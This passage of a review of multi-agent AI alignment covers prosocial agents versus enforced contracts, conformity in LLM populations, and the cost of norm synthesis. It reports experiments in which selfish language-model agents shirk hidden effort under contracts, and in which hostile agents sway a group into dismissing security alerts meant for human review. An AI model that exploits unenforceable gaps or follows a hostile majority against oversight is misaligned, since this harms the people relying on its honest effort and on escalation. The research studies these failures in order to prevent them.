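An incontractible cell does not guarantee a gap. In the repair example, a subsidy of exactly 2 makes a selfish agent indifferent between the repairs. Making the right repair is then an equilibrium in both states, and the gap disappears because the definition counts only the best equilibrium. An indifferent agent cannot be relied on to choose the right repair, but the case shows that the assumption of a gap needs checking separately. Very little concern for others can be enough, because any positive *w* would lead the agent to make the right repair.

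Huang and colleagues also claim that the gap is at least *p* × γ under any mechanism, where *p* is the probability of the least likely state and γ is the smallest welfare loss from any outcome other than the best. Without such a minimum, a designer might still get as close to the best outcome as desired, even if no mechanism reached it. In the repair example, the minimum is 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is exactly the gap for every subsidy except 2.

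This step is valid if there are finitely many states and actions and the agents don't randomise. The model assumes the first condition, but the proof also assumes the second, because it treats every equilibrium as a definite choice of actions. If agents randomise and reach the best outcome 99% of the time, the loss can be as little as a hundredth of γ. Some games have only randomised equilibria, so the minimum loss of γ does not hold for every mechanism a designer might try.

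The paper gives two situations in which the assumption holds for social dilemmas. In the first, defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so any payment based on that evidence is the same for both and cannot influence the choice. In the second, the temptation to defect exceeds the largest penalty anyone can impose. Both situations are common enough outside the laboratory that the theorem is worth taking seriously.

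But a designer can sometimes find better evidence. The platform might not diagnose a phone itself, but it could see whether the customer brings it back. If every wrong repair led to a return and the shop paid a penalty of 3 for each return, replacing the battery of a phone that needed a new port would bring the shop 2 − 3 = −1, and a selfish agent would make the right repair. If only half of the wrong repairs led to returns, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

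The economists Maskin and Tirole object more generally that if people can forecast their payoffs and commit never to renegotiate, they can write a contract in terms of payoffs without describing the possible future states of the world. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have challenged these conditions.

Prosocial agents have to know what the rule-maker does not. If the repair agent misdiagnosed one phone in five, even perfect concern for welfare would yield only 8.8. Prosocial agents also have to care about the right people. The theory counts the welfare of the agents in the game. In the market example, the two firms maximise their combined profit by dividing the market, so firms that cared about each other but not their customers would collude.

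### Language models with incomplete contracts

Huang and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. One set of experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but is risky if the other player might defect. In half the experiments, players also chose between high and low effort. A contract could require cooperation but could not mention effort, because nobody could observe it.

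The two players could negotiate a contract before playing. In one condition nobody enforced it, and in another a coding model turned it into a program that imposed fines, transferred payoffs or overrode actions. Some players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's, and the rest had neither. The table shows how often the players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff when effort was hidden, averaged over the five models.

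| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

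With enforced contracts, selfish players cooperated in 82% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 98% of the Stag Hunts, but they often put in low effort. They reached the best outcome less often than prosocial players did, by 60 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 in the Stag Hunt. Without the hidden effort, the difference was only 16 points in each game, which could have been due to chance. This fits the theory well, since contracts worked when they could cover everything that mattered, and selfish players exploited whatever the contracts left out.

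The percentages exaggerate how much welfare is at stake, however. One game that fits the paper's construction has these payoffs once a contract has forced both players to cooperate:

| | Other makes high effort | Other makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| You make high effort | 5 for you, 5 for the other | 3.5 for you, 6 for the other |
| You make low effort | 6 for you, 3.5 for the other | 3 for you, 3 for the other |

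The highest possible total payoff is 10, when both players work hard. In the best equilibrium under the contract, one player works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 9.5. If both slack, the total is 6. Without the contract, selfish players would defect and get −1 each. The contract achieves most of the possible improvement, yet 9.5 appears as a failure in the results table, just as −2 does. Measured by payoffs, players with enforced contracts got 63% of what prosocial players got without contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% in the Stag Hunt. Reaching 10 in this example would also take a lot of concern for others, because an agent would work hard alongside a hard-working partner only if it added more than twice the total payoff to its own.

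The near-perfect results for prosocial players mostly show that the models can follow an instruction, because the prompt told them to maximise the total and showed them the payoffs. The results don't show that training would produce the same disposition, and the experimenters did not test agents with only moderate concern for others.

The middle column is more surprising because most of the models behaved selfishly without instructions or a contract, but the same models usually reached the best outcome with a contract, even an unenforced one. Huang and colleagues estimate that four of the five models give little or no weight to the other player's payoff. One of the published prompts tells players to honour their commitment, which may partly explain the contract's effect. In the market experiment, written principles barely helped, but those agents were told to maximise profit. An unenforced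 rule may therefore work on agents that have no strong reason to break it.

The other set of experiments used GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a shared lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills, so the group catches 600 tons over 12 months. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover.

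Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive for about four more months. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered the catch by 28 tons when the growth rate was fixed and made no clear difference when the rate was random.

The enforced contracts failed because the agents wrote them badly. The agents set limits far below what the lake could sustain, then kept emergency limits in place after the danger had passed. When a contract was demonstrably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. With a fixed growth rate, a limit of 10 tons per agent would have been simple to write and enforce, so this result is evidence against letting these models draft the rules, not against using rules. A designer who used norm synthesis could have found the limit by simulation.

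Even when growth is random, a rule can tie the catch to the size of the stock. If the stock grows 1.5-fold instead of doubling, 50 tons become 75, and another catch of 50 leaves only 25. A rule that lets the agents take only what exceeds 50 tons would limit the catch to 25. GovSim therefore provides weaker support for the theorem than the games with hidden effort.

### Combining rules with prosocial agents

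The evidence for rules and the evidence against relying on them alone are compatible because they concern different conditions. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues used, a contract can cover every action that affects the payoffs, so the assumption behind the theorem fails. The assumption holds when effort is hidden. Huang and colleagues conclude that rules and prosociality can substitute for each other when a contract can cover everything relevant, and complement each other when it can't.

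The titles *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* and *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) don't contradict each other. The second paper recommends testing models together with the institutions they work in, which would involve varying the models, the tasks, the mix of agents, how enforcement works and whether agents can recover from a sanction.

Prosocial agents also need protection from selfish ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the lake collapse. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes the remaining 60, the lake is empty after one month. In the longer term, users have little reason to keep an agent that loses out to the others, as GPT-4o's fate under selection shows.

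Rules can reduce the losses that come from having good values. In the repair example without a subsidy, an honest agent, which always makes the right repair, gains 2 on half of the phones, or 1 on average, while a selfish agent gains 2 every time. A subsidy of 1.9 raises the honest agent's average to 1.95, so the shop gives up only 0.05 per phone by using the honest agent, instead of 1. The platform pays 0.95 per phone on average, and welfare rises by 3.

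Even a small advantage may tempt some owners to use selfish agents, so Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code and refuse to deal with any agent they cannot confirm is prosocial. In their experiments, this would mean looking for one line in a prompt. But an owner could delete the line after the inspection, and a firm may not want to show its code to competitors. Training prosociality into the model's weights would make it harder to remove, but also harder for an inspector to find.

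An enforced catch limit stops even a selfish agent from emptying the lake, so an operator needs to verify an agent's values only for behaviour that the rules cannot cover. Such behaviour, for example how hard an agent tried, often leaves no usable evidence. An agent's record is therefore least informative about its values when the operator has to depend on them.

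## Whether individually aligned agents stay aligned in groups

Operators who want to know an agent's values usually test it alone. To rely on the result in a marketplace, they must assume that a thousand agents that each pass the test will also behave well together. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* disputes this assumption for agents that share finite resources, such as computing power. Several recent experiments suggest a more basic problem that arises even when nothing is scarce. Agents' reactions to each other's choices can lead a group to an outcome that tests of its members did not predict.

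### How a population acquires a bias

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to agree on a word. Each population was usually 24 copies of one language model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each named a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed the letters and points from its last five encounters but did not mention a population, so the agent had no reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

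The populations still converged on a single letter with all four models tested, as did groups of up to 200 agents. The result is a harmless convention. Surprisingly, some letters won much more often than others, although each should win about equally often if the agents have no preference.

The cause is easiest to see with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one encounter, agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so the overall split stayed close to even. But by the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. Agents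 then met M more often, which made M more likely to match, and the population tended to settle on it.

Testing agents that have no history would miss this bias. But a single agent shows the uneven reaction, so an evaluator could find it by showing one agent both histories. The difficulty is the number of histories to check, which, with up to five remembered encounters, is 1,365 for two letters and more than ten billion for ten.

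Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions are spontaneous. They gave the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the same move as the best choice after a match, so the agents may be reproducing training data about such games. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes it trivial that the agent repeats the letter.

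In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. If agents stuck rigidly to their first successful letter, general agreement would be harder to reach, because different pairs start with different letters. The update rule also treats all letters alike, so it cannot explain why some letters win more often.

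The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, because knowing how coordination games end would not lead an agent to prefer M to Q. For an operator, the origin of the bias matters less than the fact that the usual test doesn't detect it.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially sensitive words and used populations of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ). To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. The stored probabilities differed significantly from the models' direct answers for four of the 64 histories they compared, about as many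 as chance would produce.

The table shows three ways that populations of 24 agents departed from their members' initial preferences. Each example occurred with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

| Words | Agents without a history | Population of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Favour "Mexican" | Favours "Mexican" more strongly |
| White, African | No preference | Favours "African" |
| straight, gay | Favour "straight" | Favours "gay" |

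Agents that were similar individually could also behave very differently in groups. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi converged on "her", and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

Group size also mattered. Llama populations reversed the preference for "straight" only if they had at least six agents, so the result of a pilot with five would not have held in a deployment with six. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", Flint and colleagues report that the share of runs ending with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing population sizes.

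In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome, so the agents' initial preferences strongly influence it. In a large group, chance averages out, and the outcome depends on how agents react to what they encounter. Above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few populations, such as large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", often failed to agree.

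Flint and colleagues call these results collective misalignment, but they measure misalignment against the agents' own initial preferences. Neither word is better in the game, and a group that says "gay" instead of "straight" has done nothing wrong. The results are strong evidence that tests of single agents or small groups can wrongly predict how a large group will behave, but not that the large group behaves worse.

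### Preference against conformity

In the naming game, agents gain points when their choices match. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive. Each of 50 agents supports one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, one agent sees a list of the others' opinions and states which opinion it supports. It has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt gives it no reason to agree with anyone.

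Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described the agents' choices well in almost every case. If *m* is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group, an agent chooses A with probability

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number *h* is the agent's own preference, positive if it favours A, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others while an external field pulls them all in one direction.

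As an invented example, suppose that β is 2 and *h* is 0.2 for all 50 agents. An agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, so every agent prefers A. The table shows what happens as support for B grows, ignoring the small effect of an agent not counting itself.

| Agents supporting B | Share supporting B | Chance that the next agent chooses B | Support for B tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
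| 25 | 50% | 31% | fall |
| 35 | 70% | 69% | fall slowly |
| 36 | 72% | 72.3% | rise slowly |
| 40 | 80% | 83% | rise |
| 45 | 90% | 92% | rise |
| 47 | 94% | 94% | stay the same |

If the group starts evenly divided, it moves towards A until about 99% of agents support it. If it starts with 40 supporters of B, it will probably end up with about 47, even though all 50 agents prefer A. The tipping point is between 35 and 36 supporters of B. Near that point, the group can go either way by chance.

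A slightly stronger preference removes the trap. If *h* is 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 77% of the time, and even a group that unanimously supports B drifts back to A. In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour only if β is greater than 1 and

|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.27.

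Weaker conformity also removes the trap, but it lowers the support for A that the group can reach. Suppose the agents still choose A 69% of the time at an even split, but β is only 0.9. The group then settles at about 91% support for A wherever it starts. If the agents ignored each other, support would stay around 69%. In the first example, conformity therefore raises support for A from 69% to 99% when the group starts well, but it also keeps support low when the group starts badly.

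De Marzo and colleagues plotted every combination of model and opinion pair by β and *h* in a phase diagram, with the limit as a boundary. The region where a group can get stuck contained more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, they picked 20 pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the region mostly stayed on that side, while groups outside it returned to the favoured opinion.

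For example, evenly divided groups of Gemma agents always moved towards "gender self-identification" rather than "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex classification, virtually all groups kept that opinion, and when 70% did, either opinion could win. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents' preference for renewable energy was so strong that it won from every starting point.

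A group can also keep an opinion after its cause is gone. The experimenters temporarily added agents that never changed their opinion. On the gender question, the other agents kept the new opinion after the added ones left, but on the energy question they returned to their old one. An operator who finds a group in a bad state therefore can't conclude that the original cause is still present, and removing that cause may not repair the group.

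Flint Ashery and colleagues also found tipping points in the naming game. The share of committed agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. This range is too wide to give operators a general safety margin.

De Marzo and colleagues compared three model families and found that the larger model in a family tended to follow the majority more closely, though the difference was pronounced in only one family. The agents' own preferences tended to weaken in larger groups. If these trends continue, bigger populations of more capable agents could be more likely to get stuck.

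The percentages do not show how many real decisions are at risk. "Misaligned" again means contrary to the agents' own preference, and the opinions include whether cats or dogs are better. The agents saw no arguments and had no stake in the answer. Rewording the prompt also moved some pairs across the boundary. The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but the share of cases it affects could be very different in a marketplace.

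### What predicted a vulnerable group

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to real work. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to escalate a security alert for human review or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, remembered their last five encounters and earned points for matching their partner. In some runs, the experimenters replaced several agents with hostile ones that always dismissed the alert.

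Even without hostile agents, tests of single agents were a poor way to predict how groups would behave. Two alerts differed only in one minor record, which was missing in the first and had arrived late but matched the other records in the second. A single agent dismissed the first alert with a probability of 39% and the second with 34%, and this gap nearly vanished when the prompt listed the options in the opposite order. Groups dismissed the first 26% of the time and the second 54%. The groups' ranking is more sensible, since a complete record is a better reason to dismiss an alert, so interaction can correct individual judgements as well as distort them.

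The group's normal behaviour was much more informative. Magistrali and Shani used runs without hostile agents to measure how likely an agent was to dismiss an alert when it remembered zero to five dismissals by its partners. They used this curve to forecast how often the non-hostile agents would dismiss an alert under three levels of hostile pressure. Their forecasts of 60%, 65% and 68% were all within one percentage point of the results. A forecast based on tests of a single agent was 18 points too high, even for a group with no hostile agents.

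The success is less impressive because the three results were so similar that guessing 65% each time would have been off by only 2.9 points on average. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts for groups under attack were consistently about three points too high. Still, an operator could collect the data needed for the forecasts from ordinary logs before anything went wrong.

Of the remedies, an explicit rule worked best. In one test, the prompt included a policy against dismissing an alert if a required audit record was missing. When half the group always dismissed the alert, the other agents dismissed it only 1.1% of the time, about as often as in a group without hostile agents. When the hostile agents also gave arguments, the figure rose to 4.9%, which would still mean 49 wrongly dismissed alerts in every thousand. These results fit the conformity model, in which a strong enough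 preference for the right action keeps the group from settling on the wrong one. They also suggest that norms can help trained agents stay aligned even without sanctions, by making clear what to do when others act differently.

Letting agents see each other's reasons reduced the influence of hostile agents but did not prevent sustained dismissal of alerts. With moderate pressure on the alert with the missing record, hostile agents raised dismissals by 21 points when honest agents' reasons were hidden and had almost no effect when those reasons were visible. On the other alert, visible reasons reduced the effect of an attack from 14 points to 3, but they also raised the dismissal rate without any attack from 56% to 62%. All six groups with visible reasons still reached sustained dismissal, on average slightly sooner than groups with hidden reasons.

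Magistrali and Shani also tried giving half the weight to the judgement an agent would make without seeing its partners' choices. In a pilot with two runs, this reduced the effect of an attack by 1.6 points, less than the three points they had required in advance.

Removing or replacing the hostile agents worked better. The average rate of dismissal returned close to its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. Individual groups were less steady than the average. In all four runs where the experimenters removed the hostile agents without replacing them, the remaining agents later had another period of sustained dismissal.

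This recovery seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues, whose groups could stay stuck. The difference probably comes from how strongly the agents conform. A group can have two stable states only if, at some level of support for an option, a ten-point rise in that support raises each agent's probability of choosing it by more than ten points. In the invented example with β = 2, the increase is up to 20 points. In the curve that Magistrali and Shani fitted, it is at most nine, though the margin of error reaches slightly above ten. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which De Marzo and colleagues also found to be among the less conformist models. Groups of more conformist models might not recover.

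Magistrali and Shani could not test this, because the other models they screened were almost certain about nearly every alert, which left no variation to measure. Their results therefore come from one small model and one kind of task. They also told the agents that matching would earn points, so the experiment shows how conformist agents behave but not whether agents would conform without that instruction.

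### Training agents for life in a group

Supporters of learning-based alignment can reply that the experimenters put together existing models that nobody had trained to act in groups. Training can include other agents, as it did in the apple-gathering game, and Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning with several agents could steer a population towards desirable behaviour.

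The conformity model implies that such training can aim to strengthen an agent's preference for the right option and to reduce its deference to a majority that chooses the wrong one. A designer might not need a group of agents for this. For example, a seller's agent could face simulated markets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the other sellers hide defects, and earn a reward in each market for disclosing them. This extends the usual ethical training to situations that single-agent tests leave out.

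It would be harder to train the agent to judge when the majority is right. An agent that always ignored others would stay honest among cheats, but it would also break useful conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. The training would also have to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Meta could train Muse alongside copies of itself, but not alongside assistants that competitors have yet to build. Apart from the committed agents, all the groups described above consisted of copies of one model, so they provide little evidence about markets where agents from many firms meet.

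Another reply is that the tasks were too simple. Choosing between Q and M has no consequences beyond the score, and the agents who gave opinions lost nothing by following the crowd. A seller that copies other sellers' dishonesty may face refunds, bad reviews and fines, any of which could stop dishonesty from spreading. This is a fair reason not to treat the experiments as forecasts of real harm, but it does not support the assumption that good agents make good groups, which also lacks evidence from realistic tasks.

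An experiment on consequential tasks would need a standard of right and wrong that doesn't depend on the agents' preferences. In the phone marketplace, the standard could be whether sellers disclose known defects. Suppose agents tested alone disclose them in 98% of sales. The experimenter would then run two markets with the same agents, phones and prices, one where sellers can see each other's listings and sales and one where they can't. If disclosure fell to 80% in the first and stayed at 98% in the second, contact between sellers would be the likely cause.

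The experimenter would have to repeat the experiment in many separate markets, because a hundred sellers who influence each other do not give a hundred independent results. The agents should earn money from sales and get no bonus for matching others, so that any conformity comes from the agents themselves. Some markets should mix models from different firms. Others should include agents trained to resist a dishonest majority and pair them with partners they did not meet in training.

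The experimenter would also have to run each kind of market with and without an enforced disclosure rule. If the rule kept disclosure at 98% among sellers who can see each other, an operator could manage the problem without retraining the agents. If disclosure fell only when there was no rule, the danger would be greatest for behaviour that rules can't cover, such as how hard an agent tries. The experimenter would need to vary the size of the market too, ideally up to the size the operator plans to run, because some of the word-choice results became certain only at around 10,000 agents.

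## The cost of computing norms for large populations

Because agents can behave differently in large groups, an operator would ideally search for norms in a simulation as large as the real market. The settings that Montes and Sierra published for the tax society give an idea of the cost. With 100 candidates, up to 500 rounds, 500 simulated paths of 10 steps and 200 agents, their genetic search needs at most

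100 × 500 × 500 × 10 × 200 = 50 billion

agent updates, where one update works out what happens to one agent in one step. This is an upper bound, because the search can stop early. A search that succeeded in round 20 would need only 2 billion updates.

### From 200 agents to a million

| Updates needed for | 200 agents | A million agents |
|---|---|---|
| One path | 2,000 | 10 million |
| One candidate | 1 million | 5 billion |
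| One round | 100 million | 500 billion |
| The longest possible search | 50 billion | 250 trillion |

If a program performs 100 million simple updates per second, the longest search takes about eight minutes with 200 agents and 29 days with a million. The paths are independent, so the operator could divide the million-agent search among 1,000 processors and finish in about 42 minutes. A large population is therefore not much of an obstacle when the agents are as simple as those in the tax society.

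Language models change this, because every update becomes a call to a model. At an assumed price of a hundredth of a cent per call, the longest search would cost $5 million with 200 agents and $25 billion with a million. Scoring a single candidate with a million agents would cost $500,000.

A large population may need fewer paths, though. One path with a million agents contains ten times as many individual histories as the 500 paths with 200 agents each. If the agents act mostly independently and the score is an average over them, one path per candidate could be enough, which would cut the cost from $25 billion to $50 million. But if the whole population can end up in either of two outcomes, a single path shows only one of them, however many agents it includes.

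The amount of computation sometimes grows faster than the population. Montes and Sierra's formula for the Gini index compares every pair of agents, which takes 40,000 comparisons for 200 agents and a trillion for a million. Sorting the agents by wealth first gives the same index with only about 20 million comparisons for a million agents. No such shortcut exists if every agent reacts to every other agent.

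### More norms and more values

The tax society has twelve parameters. If each could take only ten values, there would be up to a trillion combinations, and each additional parameter would multiply that number by ten. The search tests at most 50,000 candidates. It can still find good norms because it concentrates on combinations similar to those that have already done well, but it covers a smaller share of the space with each added parameter. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that their search space is relatively small, and they leave for future work the question of how the computation required grows with the size of the system.

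Scoring additional values takes little computation, since a program can apply several value semantics functions to the same final state. Searching for compromises between values takes more. Montes and Sierra ran four searches for two values, and two of those searches were for compromises.

Explaining the result of the search can take more computation than the search itself. Computing the exact Shapley value of one norm requires 2^(*n*−1) comparisons, where *n* is the number of norms. That is 8 comparisons for four norms and about 537 million for thirty. The same simulations can be reused for every norm's Shapley value, but the designer still has to score every subset of the norms, or 16 normative systems for four norms and about a billion for thirty. With sixteen norms, there are already more subsets than candidates in the search.

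A designer can instead estimate the Shapley values by switching on the norms in, say, 1,000 random orders. For thirty norms, this requires scoring fewer than 30,000 normative systems. If a norm's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 between orders, its estimated value will typically be off by about 0.006. However, the sample could miss a rare combination of norms in which that norm does harm. Montes and Sierra's check for such combinations goes through every subset, and they don't recommend it in general.

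### What the complexity theorems prove

Several theorems suggest that no algorithm can find norms quickly in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) define focal states as those that agents may start from or want to reach. A social law is useful if every agent can plan a route from any focal state to any other and be sure the route will work, whatever the other agents lawfully do. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general. A program can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

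Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a designer needs to compute a law only once, and can therefore wait longer for it than for an agent's plan. But if the computing time doubles with every element added to the problem, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, study norms learned from records of behaviour, which a designer can collect without a model of the agents. Given records labelled good or bad, the program looks for a norm that every bad record violates and no good record violates. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations, as is finding the smallest change to an existing prohibition that makes it fit the records.

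Their proof shows that a fast method for learning prohibitions would also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT problem is a list of statements such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", and solving it means deciding whether each letter can be set to true or false so that every statement holds. An invented building can illustrate how 3SAT translates into learning a prohibition. Nobody may enter the building after an alarm until an all-clear, and the learner has to work out which signals count as all-clears. Each letter is represented by two signals, one for true and one for false.

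1. An alarm followed by an entry is bad, while an alarm alone or an entry alone is fine. With some other short records, this establishes the basic prohibition.
2. A good record contains an alarm, both signals for *x* and then an entry. At least one of the two signals must therefore be an all-clear.
3. A bad record contains an alarm, the false signal for *x* and an entry, then another alarm, the true signal and another entry. The two signals can't both be all-clears, or neither entry would break the rule. Exactly one of them is, and it gives the truth value of *x*.
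4. For the statement "*x* or *y* or not *z*", a good record contains an alarm, the signals for *x* true, *y* true and *z* false, and then an entry. At least one of these signals must be an all-clear, so at least one part of the statement is true.

A prohibition that fits all the records exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With 50 letters, there are about a million billion ways to choose the all-clears.

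*Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) considers a harder version of norm synthesis, in which the normative system has several states and could, for example, treat a seller more strictly after a third complaint against it. Synthesis is then EXPTIME-complete, so the time any algorithm needs must grow exponentially in the worst case. *Normative Multiagent Systems* calls this result encouraging because it at least shows that an algorithm exists. Other versions are easy. Dell'Anna and colleagues cite a 2007 result that a program can find social laws in polynomial time if the objective is a simple condition on states.

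### What worst-case hardness leaves open

The theorems concern the hardest cases, and the proof uses records constructed to be difficult. Real traffic records might show that collisions happen at high speed, which would make a speed limit an obvious norm. Choosing norms from a catalogue with many mutually exclusive pairs is also hard in the worst case, yet Serramia and colleagues solved problems with 1,000 norms in a few seconds.

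In the proof, finding a norm is hard because of the number of signals that might matter, not the number of agents. A million people entering the building would produce more records, but a program can check a norm against each record quickly. A large population that faces few kinds of situations could therefore be easier to regulate than a small one that faces many.

Accepting an imperfect norm can also make the problem easier, but not always. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, describe three factories that must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish die only if all three dump on the same day. Banning each factory from a different day is enough, so the smallest law contains three bans.

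A simple method is to find a bad outcome that the law still allows, ban every action in it, and repeat. For the factories, this bans all nine combinations of factory and day, so no factory can ever dump. The designer could then lift unnecessary bans until only three remain, but this does not always lead to the smallest law.

Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest law is NP-hard even when agents act only once. Efficient methods can guarantee a law with at most *k* times as many bans as necessary, where *k* is the number of agents. If a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient method can guarantee a noticeably smaller multiple. With a million agents, this guarantee allows up to a million times as many bans as necessary, which is too loose to be useful. Even efficient methods can be slow for large populations, because their running time depends on the length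 of the list of bad outcomes, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

They also study the weaker aim of ensuring that somebody is always responsible if harm occurs. Banning one factory from dumping on the first day is then enough, because either of the others can save the fish by dumping on that day. Finding the smallest such law is also NP-hard, even approximately.

The problem is much more manageable if harm always comes from a pair of actions, as in a collision between two cars. The designer can then list the conflicting pairs, and the simple method bans at most twice as many actions as necessary, however many agents there are.

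### Ways to reduce the cost

Some rules need no simulation. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that one can show the benefit of keeping to the right without simulating how drivers plan their routes. They also prove that, on a square grid with *n* squares per side, a suitable traffic law lets fewer than *n* robots each reach any goal within 4*n* steps. With 1,000 squares per side, the limit is 4,000 steps, whereas reaching a goal by following a single loop through every square could take 999,999. The proof covers grids of any size, but it assumes a regular environment and robots that obey the law.

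**Heuristic search.** Montes and Sierra recommend methods such as genetic algorithms for larger systems too, but with these the designer doesn't know how far the result is from the best possible norms. The planner in *LLM Economist* reduces computation further by adjusting taxes while the simulation runs. One plotted run lasts 6,000 steps, compared with up to 250 million in the tax society's search. But each new tax schedule applies to a population that earlier schedules have already changed. In that run, the planner's policy moved about 15% of workers into lower tax brackets.

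**Mean-field models** replace individuals with a distribution. For the tax society, a program could track the share of agents in each of 100 wealth bands, separately for evaders and compliant agents. It would update 200 numbers per step whether there were 200 agents or a million. Random variation would average out, so one path per candidate would be enough. The longest search would then need 100 million updates instead of 250 trillion.

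Oin and colleagues test this kind of approximation by calculating what happens in their network game if everybody cooperates and each pool is shared equally. With their default settings, a player with *d* connections ends up with about 90 + 88*d* units, so the distribution of connections is enough to calculate inequality. For a very large network with a few highly connected players, the formula gives a Gini index of 0.312. Simulations with 50 players gave 0.284, probably because small networks lack the most connected players. The approximation should therefore improve as the population grows. But it assumes that everybody cooperates, which is what the rules are supposed to achieve. A mean-field model can also miss the effects of who deals with whom, or of a few early choices that determine which behaviour a population settles on.

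A surrogate model is a fast model trained to predict the results of a slow simulation. An operator could simulate 1,000 normative systems in full, train a surrogate on their alignment scores and use it to search through millions more. But the search favours candidates that the surrogate overrates. If 10,000 candidates all have a true alignment of 0.80 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest prediction will be about 0.99. The operator therefore has to run the top candidates through the full simulation.

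A surrogate can also replace the agents, as the stored choice probabilities did in the word-choice experiments by Flint and colleagues. This works only when agents have few possible histories, and the number of histories rises steeply with the number of options.

Simulating 1,000 agents instead of a million cuts the computation by a factor of 1,000, but it can miss rare behaviour and the effects of group size. If ten sellers in a million have found a new kind of fraud, 99% of random samples of 1,000 will contain none of them. Sampling also breaks up networks. If each agent has 100 trading partners, agents in a random sample of 1,000 will have on average only 0.1 partners each within the sample.

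### The populations used so far

The optimised rules in the research described here come from small populations. The tax society has 200 agents, and in 2026 Oin and colleagues trained their planner on networks of 50. The word-choice experiments involved around 10,000 agents but didn't optimise any rules. Using any of these rules in a market with a million agents would mean relying on a small sample.

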